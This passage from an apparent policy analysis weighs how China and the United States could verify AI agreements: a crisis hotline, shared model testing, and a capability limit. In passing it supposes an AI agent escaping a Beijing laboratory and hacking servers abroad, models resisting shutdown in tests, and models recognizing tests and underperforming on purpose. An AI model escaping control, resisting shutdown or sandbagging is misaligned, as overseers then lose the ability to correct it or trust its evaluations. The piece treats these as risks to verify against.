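| No binding limits on the agenda | Mainly US policy | Trump opposes strong regulation; Xi has asked for safeguards but has not published a detailed limit |

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. Changing the Chinese doctrine would not settle the two countries' dispute over chip controls. American officials regard the controls as a safety measure that keeps dangerous capabilities out of a rival's hands, while Chinese officials see them as proof that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back.

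China's dealings with friendlier countries would help test the explanation. If Chinese regulators let experts from Singapore or Brazil test an unreleased model, that would suggest rivalry is the main reason for keeping Americans out. If they refused everyone, secrecy within the system would be the better explanation.

### Three kinds of agreement

Verification means giving one side ways to check that the other is keeping a commitment. How much verification the two countries need depends on what they promise and how much either could gain by cheating.

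| | Incident hotline | Shared tests | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Warn the other side about serious incidents | Exchange testing methods and perhaps results | Keep every model below an agreed level |
| What needs checking | Whether a side failed to report an incident | Whether the tested model is the one in use and showed its full abilities | Whether any laboratory is secretly building a stronger model |
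| Access required | A staffed line and agreed definitions | Downloadable weights or supervised access | Knowledge of large data centres, chips, training runs and in-house models |
| Gain from cheating | Avoiding blame or embarrassment | Hiding a dangerous ability or weak safeguards | A lead over a rival that has stopped |
| Status after the Shenzhen meeting | Both governments have agreed to create one | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | No announced negotiations |

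#### An incident hotline

The hotline needs the least verification because a warning can be useful even if the recipient does not trust the sender. Suppose an agent escapes from the Beijing laboratory in the earlier examples and starts breaking into servers abroad. If Chinese officials tell their American counterparts which flaw the agent exploits, American engineers can check their own systems within hours, without visiting the laboratory.

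For a warning to reach the Americans, the laboratory has to notice the escape, tell a regulator, and trust that it will not face ruinous penalties for doing so. The regulator must then reach someone on the line who has authority to speak to a foreign government. If the laboratory took the full four hours that Chinese rules usually allow for reporting, and ministries took another twelve to approve a message, Americans would hear about the escape sixteen hours later. That may be soon enough to respond to a stolen model, but not to a fast cyberattack.

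A crisis hotline can also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. In a crisis, officials who need approval from above before speaking may find it safer to stay silent, and a system with a single centre of authority can make this problem worse. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that China and the United States need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular exercises with simulated incidents would help build that habit and show whether officials answer calls outside working hours.

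Neither side can easily detect an incident that the other conceals. Small, frequent reports would build more confidence than a promise to report only disasters, because each side could compare the reports with what its own security companies observe.

#### Shared tests

Exchanging testing methods requires almost no verification. If Chinese researchers explain how they test whether a model resists shutdown, American researchers can try the method on their own models and decide whether it works. The danger of spreading sensitive information limits these exchanges more than distrust does. A detailed test of whether a model helps build biological weapons may contain information that neither government wants to spread, and a good hacking test may reveal flaws that an intelligence agency would like to use.

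Exchanging test results is harder because a company could submit an older or weaker version of its model, or a model could recognize the test and perform badly on purpose. With an open-weight model, foreign testers can compute a digital fingerprint of the published file to confirm that both sides tested the same version, then repeat the experiment. A closed model would require supervised access, perhaps on a computer that lets testers ask the model questions but not copy its weights.

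As a modest first step, each country could run the same tests on the same open-weight model and compare the scores. If the Chinese team found that the model tried to avoid shutdown in 15% of trials and the American team found 35%, they could look for the cause in their methods before either accused the other of bad faith. The exercise would reveal no company's secrets and would produce the kind of comparable evidence that Qiao and colleagues recommend.

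#### A capability limit

A limit on how capable AI may become would require far more intrusive checks. The two governments would first need a measure of capability that developers could not easily manipulate. Each would then have to be convinced that the other had no secret project, including in military or intelligence agencies, whose work neither government publishes.

Large data centres are the best starting point for verification because they use a great deal of electricity, and satellites can see their construction and cooling equipment. But satellite images cannot show whether a building full of chips is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Checking that would require inspectors, records from the chips, or sealed monitoring devices, and both countries would worry that these could be used to steal designs or disable equipment. Better training methods also reduce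 the computing power needed for a given capability, so a threshold based on computing power would need frequent revision.

American chip controls also complicate verification. The United States can keep fairly good records of chips that its companies sell legally, but every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers, whose deliveries are harder for American officials to count. Washington may judge that slowing Chinese AI is worth that loss of information, but it would then know less about how much computing power China has when it tried to verify a limit.

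The Chinese state could probably enforce a capability limit on its known developers faster than the American government could, but it would have difficulty proving to Washington that it had done so. Chinese leaders would also want proof about American laboratories, most of whose strongest models are closed to them. Neither side has offered the access that such proof would require.
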